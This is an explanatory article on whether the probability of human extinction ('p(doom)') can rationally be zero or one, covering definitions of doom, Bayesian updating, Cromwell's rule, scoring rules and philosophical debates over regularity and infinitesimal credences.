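# Can the probability of doom be zero or one? Extreme probabilities and the Doomsday Argument

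## What a probability of doom is, and what zero and one would mean

The probability of doom, often shortened to "p(doom)", is the probability that humanity will become extinct. Many people also use the short form for wider catastrophes, especially those that artificial intelligence might cause. Probabilities run from zero, which here would mean that extinction has no chance of happening, to one, which would mean that it is certain. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether a rational person may assign either extreme to any matter of fact. The Doomsday Argument is the best known of a family of arguments that start from little more than our own existence and our place in human history and lead to surprisingly strong conclusions about how long humanity will last.

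The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the shorthand "P(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and AI. He was asking why other people's figures had so consistently been too high. The term spread beyond that community in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and several well-known researchers began to warn publicly about AI. By the autumn of 2026, Harford (2026) was calling it suddenly mainstream in *The problem with P(doom)*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom some people credit with coining the term, dislikes it. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he compares it to the made-up "AI timelines" that he spent two decades telling people not to trade at parties. He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction.

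Numbers are useful because words are more ambiguous. *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that "I'm optimistic" may mean a probability below 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another. Neither speaker will notice the difference. But a number helps only if both speakers use it for the same outcome.

### The event, the horizon and the condition

"Doom" has at least five meanings in this literature. *Disambiguating Doom*, a post on LessWrong, separates them:

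- Billions of people die.
- No humans survive.
- The future loses a large part of its potential moral value, perhaps all of it (an "existential" disaster, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "existential risk").
- The total number of observers who ever exist turns out to be small, not much larger than the number who have existed so far.
- Earth never colonises the stars or does anything else that would be visible from far away.

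One of these outcomes can easily happen without the others. A nuclear war could kill billions and leave survivors who recover and settle the galaxy. A permanent dystopia would ruin most of the future's value while people went on living in it. The Doomsday Argument strictly concerns the fourth meaning, which also differs from extinction. If people stopped having children and lived forever, there would be no new observers, but humanity would never die out. Extinction could also come so late that an enormous number of people had already lived.

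Philosophers have not settled on one definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses four broad approaches, the first of which is human extinction. In discussions of AI, the usual difficulty is whether to count disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. *Levels of Doom* describes "doom" as ambiguous between disempowerment and extinction, and also about when to judge the outcome. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of the 21 forum readers who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but it shows that people who quote these figures don't all mean the same thing by them.

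A reader's comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) illustrates how people can misunderstand each other when they define doom differently. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob gives about 5%, meaning that AI kills everyone. Alice concludes that Bob thinks disempowerment is improbable, but he puts it at 95% and considers it worth accepting. Their numbers obscure both their agreement that disempowerment is likely and their disagreement about whether it is acceptable. Extinction is the most clearly defined of the candidate events, and "doom" without a qualifier is best reserved for it.

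A probability of doom also depends on its horizon, the period it covers. King found people using "p(doom)" for the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, and for the probability that it does so within 80 to 200. King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any time in the indefinite future. Harford recommends the approach of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, which is to tie the forecast to something objective and set a deadline. Tetlock is part of a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which has AI systems make such forecasts. Harford reports that they put the probability of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Both forecasts are for the same event, which falls well short of extinction, but the upper bound is ten times higher for the later deadline.

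"Ever" is a much longer horizon than 2050. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is a constant one in a thousand per century. The probability of surviving $n$ centuries is then $0.999^n$, and the probability of extinction within them is $1 - 0.999^n$. The probability of extinction is about 0.07% by 2100, 63% within 100,000 years, and about 99.995% within a million years. So two people who agree on every fact about the risk could answer "practically zero" and "practically one" because they have different horizons in mind. If the risk stayed constant forever, the probability of extinction ever happening would be one, but that is a large assumption.

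Finally, a probability of doom should state any condition it assumes. The conditional probability of $A$ given $B$, written $P(A \mid B)$, is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of $B$. King's list includes the probability that we die shortly after the arrival of AI with general human abilities, given that it arrives, and the same for AI far beyond human abilities. Someone who gives extinction a 20% probability if such AI arrives, and gives its arrival 50%, must give the two together only 10%. A probability that assumes we carry on as we are may also differ a good deal from one that allows for people changing course. According to *What is "p(doom)"?*, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen complains that people in the AI industry treat the figure as fixed regardless of what they themselves do.

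### Credence, chance and frequency

Even with the event, the horizon and the condition in place, "probability" can refer to different kinds of thing. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. A physical chance belongs to the world whatever anyone believes: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a radium atom, whose probability of decaying within a year is roughly 0.0004. A frequency is a proportion, the share of cases in some class that turn out a certain way. (The encyclopedia also lists the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, which is close to what people have in mind when they speak of the credence one ought to have.)

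Credence, frequency and chance are connected. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher who helped found the theory of credence, asked how confident a person should be that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome. He answered that the best credence is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. David Lewis proposed a similar rule for chance, the Principal Principle. Put simply, someone who knows that the chance of an event is $x$, and has no inside information about how it turns out, should have credence $x$ in it.

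Zero and one mean something different in each case. A frequency of one means that every member of the class had the outcome in question. Every other species of the genus *Homo* has died out, so the frequency of extinction among them is one, but that does not make it certain that our own species will die out. Humanity's own extinction has no useful frequency, because it can happen at most once.

A chance of one means that the state of the world and its laws rule out every other outcome (apart from a technicality about infinite sets of possibilities). People can still reasonably be unsure of an outcome whose chance is zero or one. Once a tossed coin has landed, for example, the chance of heads is already zero or one, but someone who has not looked still reasonably has a credence of one half. Likewise, if the laws of nature are deterministic, then on the usual understanding of chance, the chance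 of extinction by 2100 is already zero or one, but this doesn't justify anyone in feeling certain about whether it will happen.

A credence of one is complete conviction. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti measured credence through betting: a person's credence in a claim is $p$ if she would buy or sell, for $p$ units, a bet that pays one unit if the claim is true. A person with credence one would pay one unit for a bet that can return at most one unit. A person with credence zero would promise, for nothing in return, to pay one unit if the claim is true. This measure is awkward for doom because a winner would have no use for the money. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair, whether or not she ever makes the bet.

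When people state a probability of doom, they are nearly always stating a credence. They may base it on frequencies or on a model of physical chances, but no instrument measures it.

### "Almost surely", and almost zero

Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms, the standard foundation of probability theory, require that no probability be negative, that the set of all possibilities have probability one, and that the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens equal the sum of their probabilities. The axioms therefore allow probabilities of zero and one, with zero for a logical contradiction and one for a logical truth. They don't determine which other claims, if any, should have either probability.

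Mathematicians say that an event with probability one happens "almost surely", because probability one does not guarantee that the event will happen. If you toss a fair coin for ever, the probability that the first $n$ tosses all land tails is $(1/2)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. So the probability that heads never comes up is exactly zero, and the probability that it eventually comes up is exactly one. Yet the coin could land tails for ever. By the same calculation, every endless sequence of heads and tails has probability zero, and the coin must produce one of them.

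Probability one can differ from certainty only when there are infinitely many possibilities. If every face of a die has a probability above zero, an event with probability one must include every face, so it cannot fail to happen. But asking whether humanity will "ever" go extinct sets no time limit, which allows infinitely many possibilities. A model in which extinction has probability one over unlimited time may still include histories in which humanity never dies out, as long as their total probability is zero.

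In conversation, "0%" usually stands for a small probability, one the speaker may well consider too small to bother with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same effect in betting. If the prize divides into only 100 parts, bets cannot distinguish the probability of a logical contradiction, which is zero, from that of a fair coin landing heads eight times in a row, which is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. Anyone who reports in whole percentage points will round both 1 in 256 and one in a billion to 0%. Whether such a probability is too small to matter depends on the stakes. For an event that would kill eight billion people, 1 in 256 corresponds to an expected loss of about 31 million lives. Similarly, "100%" may stand for 99.6%.

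### Changing a credence

A credence should move when evidence comes in. A prior is the credence before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the credence afterwards. The arithmetic is simplest with odds, which compare the probability of a claim with the probability that it is false: a probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$, Bayes' theorem then reads

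$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

or in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. The formula follows directly from the definition of conditional probability. Write out $P(H \mid E)$ and $P(\text{not } H \mid E)$ as fractions, divide the one by the other, and the probability of the evidence itself cancels.

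Ramsey's toadstools can serve as an example, with invented numbers. One toadstool in ten is poisonous, so the prior odds that a given one is poisonous are 1 to 9. Yellow toadstools make up 60% of the poisonous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. A walker finds a yellow toadstool. The likelihood ratio is 60/10 = 6, so the posterior odds are 6 to 9 and the posterior probability is 6/15, or 40%. The toadstool is still more likely to be harmless. Counting gives the same answer: among 100 toadstools, 6 of the 10 poisonous ones and 9 of the 90 harmless ones are yellow, so 6 of the 15 yellow toadstools are poisonous. If the walker then notices a smell that is three times as common among poisonous yellow toadstools as among harmless yellow ones, the odds rise to 18 to 9, and the toadstool is now more likely to be poisonous, with a probability of two in three.

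Everyone's birth rank, which is their position in the order of all human births, counting from 1, is evidence about humanity's future. Proponents of the Doomsday Argument hold that a rank as low as ours is more probable if few people will ever live than if a great many will. They conclude that learning our rank should raise our credence that humanity will end sooner, with fewer people in total.

Can a rational person assign human extinction a probability of zero or one? How would doing so affect how that person learns and makes decisions? Can reasoning from our own existence, or from when in history we were born, ever lead to a probability of exactly zero or one?

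## What starting at zero or one does to learning and to decisions

No evidence can change a prior of exactly zero or exactly one, as long as the person updates by Bayes' theorem. The proof is short. The probability that a hypothesis $H$ and some evidence $E$ are both true cannot exceed the probability of $H$ alone. So if $P(H) = 0$, then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)} = \frac{0}{P(E)} = 0$$

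for any evidence whose own probability is above zero. A prior of one for $H$ is a prior of zero for "not $H$", which stays at zero for the same reason, so $H$ stays at one. The statistician David Draper, in *STAT 131*, a course at the University of California, Santa Cruz, set the proof as a quiz question, with a COVID-19 test as the example. A doctor who starts out certain that a patient is not infected will remain certain however many tests come back positive.

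Wagenmakers and Matzke (2024) argue in *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up* that learning requires at least two rival hypotheses. In their example, a young piranha notices distant movement that could come from wounded prey or a healthy piranha. It swims closer and sees violent thrashing, which makes wounded prey more plausible. A piranha that was already certain of the source would have learned nothing about it by looking.

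### Cromwell's rule

The British statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice to avoid priors of zero or one "Cromwell's rule". According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, Oliver Cromwell wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650, while camped outside Edinburgh, hoping to end its support for the return of Charles II. He asked its members to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

The exact rule is a little more permissive than the slogan. Lindley (2000) states in *The philosophy of statistics* that $P(A \mid B)$, where $B$ is what a person knows or assumes, may equal one only if $A$ follows logically from $B$. It may therefore equal zero only if $B$ logically rules $A$ out. The rule permits certainty about arithmetic and about a matter of fact that a person's knowledge already settles.

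In his best-known example, from *Making Decisions* (quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's rule*), Lindley advises leaving a little probability, perhaps only one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. If you start at zero, even "an army of astronauts returning with samples of the said cheese" would leave your probability at zero.

A probability of one in a million is a strong opinion, but it takes little evidence to overturn it. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 999,999 and a piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100. The posterior odds are then 100 to 999,999, or about 1 to 10,000. Two more pieces of evidence of the same strength bring the odds to about even.

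| Prior | After one piece of evidence | After three pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 50% |
| 1% | about 50% | about 99.99% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three pieces of evidence have to be independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one doesn't change the probability of the others. Three newspapers that copy the same astronaut's report count as roughly one piece. John D. Cook, who writes about mathematics and statistics, compares a tiny prior to a sceptical mind and a zero prior to a closed one.

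People can also assign zero without meaning to, by leaving a possibility off their list. *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of *Probability theory* (2003) by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, gives an example. A factory has eleven machines that make widgets. Ten of them make one defective widget in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. An inspector picks a box at random, tests 50 widgets from it, and finds them all defective. If those are the only two hypotheses, the inspector must conclude that the box came from the eleventh machine, with a probability about $10^{-14}$ short of one. This is absurd, since a machine that makes one defective widget in three would almost never make 50 defective widgets in a row.

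Jaynes then adds the hypothesis that the machine has badly malfunctioned and 99% of its widgets are defective, and gives it a prior of one in a million. Eleven defective widgets in a row are then enough to make this hypothesis more likely than not. Someone who estimates the probability of extinction by adding up asteroids, pandemics and other known causes repeats the inspector's mistake if they treat the list as complete. Restricting a number to a range has the same effect. Cook told a reader that someone who is sure a probability lies between zero and some small value has given every larger value a prior of zero.

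### Log odds and lasting disagreement

Jaynes recommended measuring credence on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\text{log odds} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The statistician I. J. Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) had already used the logarithm of the odds, under the name "plausibility". On this scale, a credence of 50% is 0 decibels, odds of 10 to 1 are 10 decibels, and a credence of one in a million is about −60 decibels. The advantage is that people can update on evidence by adding instead of multiplying. A likelihood ratio of 100 adds 20 decibels whatever the starting point, so three independent pieces of evidence of that strength take someone from −60 to 0, as in the table.

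Jaynes also found that the scale helped his intuition. The difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 meant little to him, but the difference between 30 and 40 decibels did. Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. The step from 0.502 to 0.503 looks larger than the step from 0.9999 to 0.99999, but the first takes about 0.02 decibels of evidence and the second takes 10.

Zero and one lie at minus and plus infinity on this scale. Reaching either end from a finite point takes infinitely strong evidence, and someone who starts at an end cannot leave it. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* quotes Rafal Smigrodski, who allows that he might legitimately be sure of something but objects that he could never undo that certainty: "I don't like the idea of not being able to change my mind, ever."

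The difference matters most when people disagree. Suppose an optimist gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.0001 and a pessimist gives it 0.9999, which puts them at −40 and +40 decibels. Both then receive evidence for extinction that they agree is worth 80 decibels. The optimist moves to +40 decibels, or 0.9999, and the pessimist moves to +120 decibels, about one trillionth below one. They are still 80 decibels apart because the evidence moves both by the same amount, but their probabilities now differ by only 0.0001. Equally strong evidence against extinction would have brought their probabilities together near zero.

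Eighty decibels of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 100 million, equivalent to four independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 100 each. After two of these pieces, the optimist would be at 50% and the pessimist would be almost certain, so the disagreement can remain large for a long time. But if the optimist had started at exactly zero and the pessimist at exactly one, no amount of evidence would have brought them closer, even if they agreed about the strength of every piece.

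Lindley argues that scientists with different priors typically come to agree as data accumulate, and that the apparent objectivity of science is really this consensus. People who start at zero and one can't come to agree this way. Open-minded people can also fail to agree if they interpret the evidence differently. *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, another part of Jaynes's book, discusses experiments from which a believer could calculate a probability of telepathy beginning with more than 100 nines, yet Jaynes still did not believe in it. A sceptic can react this way without a prior of zero, because error or trickery may explain the same results better.

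### Observing what one was certain would not happen

Suppose a woman is certain that humanity will be extinct by the end of 2030, and on 1 January 2031 she wakes up. Let $H$ be extinction by the end of 2030 and $E$ the observation that she is alive. The probability she gave to $E$ was

$$P(E) = P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H) = 0 \times 1 + P(E \mid \text{not } H) \times 0 = 0$$

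To apply Bayes' theorem, she would then have to divide zero by zero, which is undefined. In practice she would admit that she had been wrong and choose a new prior. That is sensible, but Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which prior she should choose.

Taking a limit does not, in general, fill the gap either. *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (Lindley, 1980) illustrates this with Borel's paradox. A point is chosen at random in a square with sides of length one, and $X$ and $Y$ are its distances from the left and bottom edges. The probability that it falls exactly on the diagonal from the bottom left corner is zero. If it does fall there, the probability that it is in the upper half of the diagonal depends on which limit we take, and learning that the point is on the diagonal does not determine which limit is right. The answer is 1/2 if we treat the diagonal as the limit of a narrow strip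 in which $X - Y$ is close to zero, but 3/4 if we treat it as the limit of a narrow wedge in which $X/Y$ is close to one, because the wedge is wider near the top.

A man who had given extinction by the end of 2030 ($H$) a credence of 10% could update on finding himself alive after that date, because that observation had a probability above zero. He could not be alive if humanity were extinct, so updating would take his credence in $H$ from 10% to exactly zero.

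An exact zero can arise only from a prior of zero or from evidence that the hypothesis makes impossible. To see why, write out the posterior after $n$ pieces of evidence:

$$P(H \mid E_1, \ldots, E_n) = \frac{P(H) \times P(E_1 \mid H) \times P(E_2 \mid H, E_1) \times \cdots \times P(E_n \mid H, E_1, \ldots, E_{n-1})}{P(E_1, \ldots, E_n)}$$

A product of finitely many numbers is zero only if one of them is zero, so a credence in $H$ can reach zero only if $P(H)$ started at zero or some piece of evidence had probability zero under $H$. Evidence with a small but nonzero probability under $H$ can bring the credence arbitrarily close to zero, but finitely many updates on such evidence never make it exactly zero. A credence of exactly one in $H$ requires a credence of exactly zero in "not $H$", so the same reasoning applies.

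Evidence can legitimately lower a hypothesis's probability to zero if the evidence itself is certain, and Cromwell's rule, as Lindley states it, allows this. But the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that we often cannot formulate any sentence about our evidence that we are prepared to treat as certain. He proposed instead taking the hypothesis's probability if the evidence is true and its probability if the evidence is false, then averaging the two, weighting each by one's new credence in that case.

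A birdwatcher is 90% confident that a species has died out. She then glimpses a bird through leaves and is 95% confident that it was a living member of the species. If she is right, the species is not extinct. If she is mistaken, her credence in extinction should be about what it was before. Her credence should therefore now be roughly $0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 0.9$, or 4.5%. It would fall to exactly zero only if she were certain of what she saw.

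### How scoring rules punish certainty

Forecasters often measure the quality of a probability with a scoring rule, which sets a penalty once the outcome is known. Lindley describes one that de Finetti used, in which the penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Weather forecasters have trained with this approach, and the penalty is now better known as the Brier score. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The two scores compare as follows, with logarithms to base 2.

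| Probability given to what happened | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999998 | 19.9 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

A forecaster who is certain and wrong even once has an infinitely bad average logarithmic score, however good her other forecasts are. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the same mistake is one point, only 0.000002 more than if she had given the outcome that occurred a probability of one in a million.

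The logarithmic penalty better matches what happens to beliefs. Its total over a series of forecasts is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole series of outcomes, so an infinite total means that she gave what actually happened a probability of zero. But it works poorly for comparing people who round their answers to whole percentages, since a single "0%" for an event that happens makes the total infinite, however good their other forecasts were.

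Neither score gives a person who really is certain any reason to hedge. If her credence in an event is $q$ and she states $p$, her expected Brier penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. The logarithmic score has the same property. Someone with a credence of one expects no penalty at all for saying so.

This fails for extinction, because no one would be left to score the forecasts. People can penalise a forecaster only if humanity survives past 2100, and then only for having given extinction too high a probability. The expected Brier penalty that anyone could collect is therefore $(1-q)p^2$, which is smallest at $p = 0$ for every $q$ below one, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would always say zero.

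### Precautions

Lindley (1990), in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, gives the standard Bayesian rule for decisions: choose the option with the smallest expected loss, using your credences after seeing the data. Suppose extinction would be a loss of $L$ and a precaution costs $c$. Leaving aside any other benefits, the precaution is worth taking if

$$L \times \big[P(\text{doom} \mid \text{no precaution}) - P(\text{doom} \mid \text{precaution})\big] > c$$

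For a given loss, the expected benefit of a precaution depends only on the difference between the probability of doom with and without it. If we count the loss as eight billion lives, lowering the probability from 20% to 19%, or from 99% to 98%, saves 80 million lives in expectation. Halving a probability of one in a million saves 4,000 lives in expectation.

Someone who puts the probability of extinction at exactly zero believes there is no risk to reduce, and someone who puts it at exactly one whatever we do believes that no precaution could reduce it, so neither has any reason to pay for precautions. They also have no reason to fund research into the risk, because no finding could change their minds. Small departures from the extremes can change this. A pessimist who thinks extinction is at least 99.9% likely whatever we do can still believe that a precaution would lower the probability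 by a tenth of a percentage point, which would save eight million lives in expectation.

The words "whatever we do" are essential here. An overall P(doom) averages over what people might do:

$$P(\text{doom}) = P(\text{precaution})\,P(\text{doom} \mid \text{precaution}) + P(\text{no precaution})\,P(\text{doom} \mid \text{no precaution})$$

Suppose a woman is 90% confident that governments will take some precaution. She puts extinction at 1% if they do and 50% if they don't, so her overall figure is $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 50\%$, or 5.9%. Her neighbour thinks the precaution is useless and puts extinction at 5.9% either way. They have the same P(doom), but she thinks the precaution lowers the risk by 49 percentage points, while he thinks it has no effect. Her figure is low largely because she expects governments to act, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason for them not to.

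If a person gives extinction an overall probability of exactly zero, she must also give it probability zero under every course of action she thinks has any chance of happening. The same holds for one. The only exceptions are actions she is certain nobody will take. For example, she might be certain of extinction only because she is certain that nobody will adopt the one precaution that would prevent it. She can't calculate the probability of extinction given that precaution from the definition of conditional probability, since that again means dividing zero by zero, but she can still judge what the precaution would do. If she could take it herself, she would have an excellent reason to do so, and she ought to reconsider her certainty that nobody will.

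Conditional probabilities can also mislead when an action is a sign of danger. If governments build shelters mainly when they have secret information about a threat, extinction could be more probable given shelters than given none, even though the shelters help. A decision about building them should depend on what they would change with everything else about the situation held fixed.

Certainty that humanity will die out *eventually* doesn't remove the reason to reduce the risk of extinction. With a constant risk of one in a thousand per century, the expected time to extinction is 1,000 centuries. Halving the risk doubles that time to 2,000 centuries, although the probability of eventual extinction is one in both cases.

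## Whether a rational person may assign zero or one

A credence that can never leave zero does no harm if the claim is impossible. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can give a credence of zero to a claim that might be true. Many hold that this is irrational, however unlikely the claim seems. They accept regularity, the principle that a rational person's credence in a claim is zero only if the claim is impossible, and one only if it could not be false.

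### Four meanings of "possible"

Weng Hong Tang, in *Regularity Reformulated*, separates four versions of the principle, which differ in what a person may be certain of:

- The logical version, from the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony, allows certainty only about truths of logic.
- The metaphysical version, from David Lewis, allows it about anything that could not have been otherwise. Many philosophers put "water is H₂O" in this class, although chemists had to discover it.
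- The epistemic version, from Robert Stalnaker, allows it about anything the person knows.
- The doxastic version (from the Greek for belief) allows it about anything the person believes. The philosopher Alan Hájek formulated this version but accepts none of the four.

Tang's examples show how much these versions differ. The table lists whether each version allows a person to be certain of a claim.

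| Claim | Logical | Metaphysical | Epistemic | Doxastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I exist | no | no | yes, if she knows it | yes, if she believes it |
| Water is H₂O | no | yes | yes, if she knows it | yes, if she believes it |
| No asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BC | no | no | yes, if she knows it | yes, if she believes it |

The logical and metaphysical versions look too strict. They imply that it is irrational to be certain that you exist, which seems wrong, and that an all-knowing being who was certain of every truth would be irrational too. The epistemic and doxastic versions look too lenient. Most people believe that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BC, and perhaps they know it, but their evidence is hardly beyond question. Tang points out that defenders of regularity want people to keep an open mind about this kind of claim.

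Shimony's own formulation is less strict because it concerns conditional credences. A person's credence in one claim given another may be one only if the second logically implies the first. Lindley states Cromwell's rule the same way. This version lets a person become certain of a claim after learning evidence that implies it. Lewis gets a similar result by applying regularity only to a person's initial credences, before she has learned anything about the world.

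Kenny Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, uses a doxastic version of regularity based on certainty instead of belief, which says that a person has credence one in a claim only if she is certain of it. A woman who is certain that humanity will be extinct by 2100 complies with this condition. To criticise her, we need the further premise that a rational person starts out treating every logical possibility as open.

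### The charge of dogmatism

Lewis and Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, both argued that a credence of zero in something possible is a refusal to learn. Easwaran reconstructs their argument from premises like these:

1. When a person learns some evidence, her new credence in a claim is her old conditional credence in it, given the evidence.
2. That conditional credence is her credence in the claim and the evidence together, divided by her credence in the evidence.
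3. For any claim that could be true, some possible evidence would make it reasonable to believe the claim.

The proof in the last section shows that a credence of zero then stays at zero whatever she learns, so she will keep disbelieving the claim when she ought to believe it.

Easwaran's objection is that conditional credence need not work by division. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, treated it as basic and required only that

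$$P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(A \text{ and } B)$$

When $P(B)$ is zero, this equation holds for any value of $P(A \mid B)$. Suppose a dart lands on a board, and a woman gives each exact point a credence of zero. If she then learns that it landed on one of two particular points, her credence in each can sensibly be one half. So a credence can rise from zero if the evidence also had a credence of zero.

A defender of regularity may reply that nobody ever learns anything so precise. Easwaran answers that, if so, nobody could have evidence for a claim about an exact point, so refusing to believe it is not stubborn.

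Someone who gives extinction by 2100 a credence of zero can't use this defence. The relevant evidence is ordinary, such as astronomers' reports of a huge asteroid heading towards the Earth, and she presumably gives such reports positive credence in advance. For evidence like that, Popper's rule gives the same result as the usual one, and her credence in extinction stays at zero.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) noticed that the worry about dogmatism counts against extremely small priors as well as priors of zero. We think people should be able to confirm the theory of relativity in practice, not merely given infinite time. A prior of $10^{-1000}$ satisfies regularity, but it takes 500 independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 100, to raise it to about even odds. For anyone who will see less evidence than that, such a prior is about as bad as zero.

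### Bets that can lose and cannot win

Shimony defended regularity in 1955 with an argument about betting. Philosophers already had a similar argument for the ordinary laws of probability. A person whose credences break those laws will regard a set of bets as fair even though together they are guaranteed to lose her money. Such a set is called a "Dutch book". Shimony also required credences to be "strictly coherent", meaning that they never lead a person to accept bets that could lose and cannot win.

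On de Finetti's betting measure, someone with zero credence in a claim treats £0 as a fair price for selling a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true. The seller could lose £1 and could not gain anything. No rational person would call that fair unless they thought the claim impossible.

The same thing can happen to people who never state a zero. The blog post *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* describes someone who has a credence of 50% that it will rain tomorrow and 50% that it will rain and be hot. This person will sell for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it rains, and buy for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it rains and is hot. If it rains and is hot, the payments cancel, and if it stays dry, neither bet pays. But if it rains and is cold, the person loses £10. Similarly, a forecaster who gives 30% to a nuclear war this century, and 30% to a nuclear war this century that humanity survives, has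 given zero to a nuclear war that nobody survives.

Easwaran accepts that a bet at a better price than one's credence is favourable, but rejects the assumption that a bet at exactly that price must be fair. The standard Dutch book argument still works, because it guarantees a loss of some definite size, and shifting each price slightly in the bettor's favour still leaves a loss. Shimony's argument fails, because a woman who gives a proposition zero credence can decline to sell a bet on it for nothing, since the bet could cost her money and could not make her any.

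This tie-breaker works only when the price is exactly zero, so it is much less useful for decisions about extinction. If this woman gave extinction by 2100 a credence of zero, she could accept a free precaution, since it might help and can't hurt, but she would still refuse one that cost a penny.

### More probable than the impossible

Easwaran suspects that people are really persuaded by another, simpler argument for regularity. A claim that could be true is more likely than a contradiction. If one claim is more likely than another, its probability is a higher number. A contradiction has probability zero, so any claim that could be true must have a probability above zero.

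There can be too many possibilities for each to have a positive probability. In any collection of mutually exclusive possibilities, at most 10 can have a probability of 1/10 or more, since 11 would add up to more than one. In general, at most $n$ can have a probability of $1/n$ or more. Every positive real number is at least $1/n$ for some $n$, so we could list all the possibilities with positive probability by taking $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. But the points on a dartboard are uncountable, which means that even an infinite list cannot contain them all. All but countably many of the points must therefore have probability zero, although the dart can hit any of them.

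Easwaran gives a more realistic case. Physicists have measured many constants of nature only to within some range. Each exact value in the range might be the true one, and these values cannot all have a positive real probability.

Infinitely many possibilities don't always cause this trouble. The years in which humanity might end form a list, so a person can give each of them a positive credence. She could give 1/4 to the first year, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for humanity never ending.

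### Infinitesimals and the endless run of heads

In 1980, Skyrms and Lewis proposed to preserve regularity by allowing infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s how to add such numbers to the real numbers, forming a system called the hyperreals in which the ordinary rules of arithmetic still hold. Each point on the dartboard could then have an infinitesimal probability of being hit.

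In 2007, the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that this cannot work for an endless run of heads. In Easwaran's retelling, someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever, and one second after the first toss, someone else starts doing the same with a second fair coin. Let $A$ be the event that the first coin always lands heads, $A'$ the event that it lands heads on every toss after the first, and $B$ the event that the second coin always lands heads.

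1. $A$ requires everything that $A'$ does and also heads on the first toss, which is independent of the rest. So $P(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}P(A')$.
2. $A'$ and $B$ concern fair coins tossed at exactly the same moments. So $P(A') = P(B)$.
3. $B$ and $A$ are both endless runs of heads from the first toss of a fair coin, and it should not matter that one run starts a second later. So $P(B) = P(A)$.

It follows that $P(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}P(A)$. Only zero equals half of itself, even when infinitesimals are allowed.

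Defenders of infinitesimals have to reject one of the two equalities. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson’s coin-tossing argument*, denies that the events Williamson equates have the same structure, and argues that a reframed version of the argument also fails. But anyone who rejects an equality must accept either that the probability of an endless run of heads depends on when the tossing starts, or that two fair coins tossed at the same moments have different probabilities of always landing heads.

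The same trouble arises for events that take only a finite time, as *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* shows with a dartboard. The board has an endless series of lines from the centre to the edge, each one radian (about 57 degrees) further round than the last. No two lines coincide, because the number of radians in a full turn is not a ratio of whole numbers. Rotating the pattern by one radian moves every line to the place of the next, which gives the original pattern without its first line. If every possible outcome adds something to the probability, the dart must be less likely to hit the rotated pattern than the original. So someone who accepts regularity cannot treat all rotations of the board alike, even if she knows nothing about who is throwing or how. Other examples in the paper use patterns that don't overlap, so the result can't be dismissed as a case of the whole being larger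 than its part.

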